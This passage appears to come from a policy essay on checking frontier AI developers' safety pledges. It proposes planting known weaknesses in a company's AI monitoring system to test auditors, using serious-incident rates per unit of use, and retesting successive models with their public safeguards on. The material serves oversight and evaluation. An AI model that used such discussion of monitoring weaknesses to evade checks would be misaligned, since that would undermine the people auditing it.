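Planting flaws would be a particularly good way to test the auditors. If a government laboratory put 20 known weaknesses into a company's monitoring system and the auditor found only 5, a clean report from that auditor would be weak evidence that a system was sound. Developers would have to agree to the test, and the laboratory would have to remove the flaws afterwards.

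Accident counts need more care because better monitoring can raise the number of reported incidents even while safety improves. Serious incidents are harder to hide, so they are the better measure. The amount of use also matters. If serious incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate would have fallen by a third.

Comparing signatories with other companies will be difficult. King and Lenox could do this for chemicals because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. The new state laws on AI incidents may eventually provide similar data, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the largest have signed most of the pledges. Repeating the same tests on successive models from each company would probably give clearer results sooner. The tests would have to cover the public versions' safeguards, which AISI switched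 off for its hardest cyber tests.
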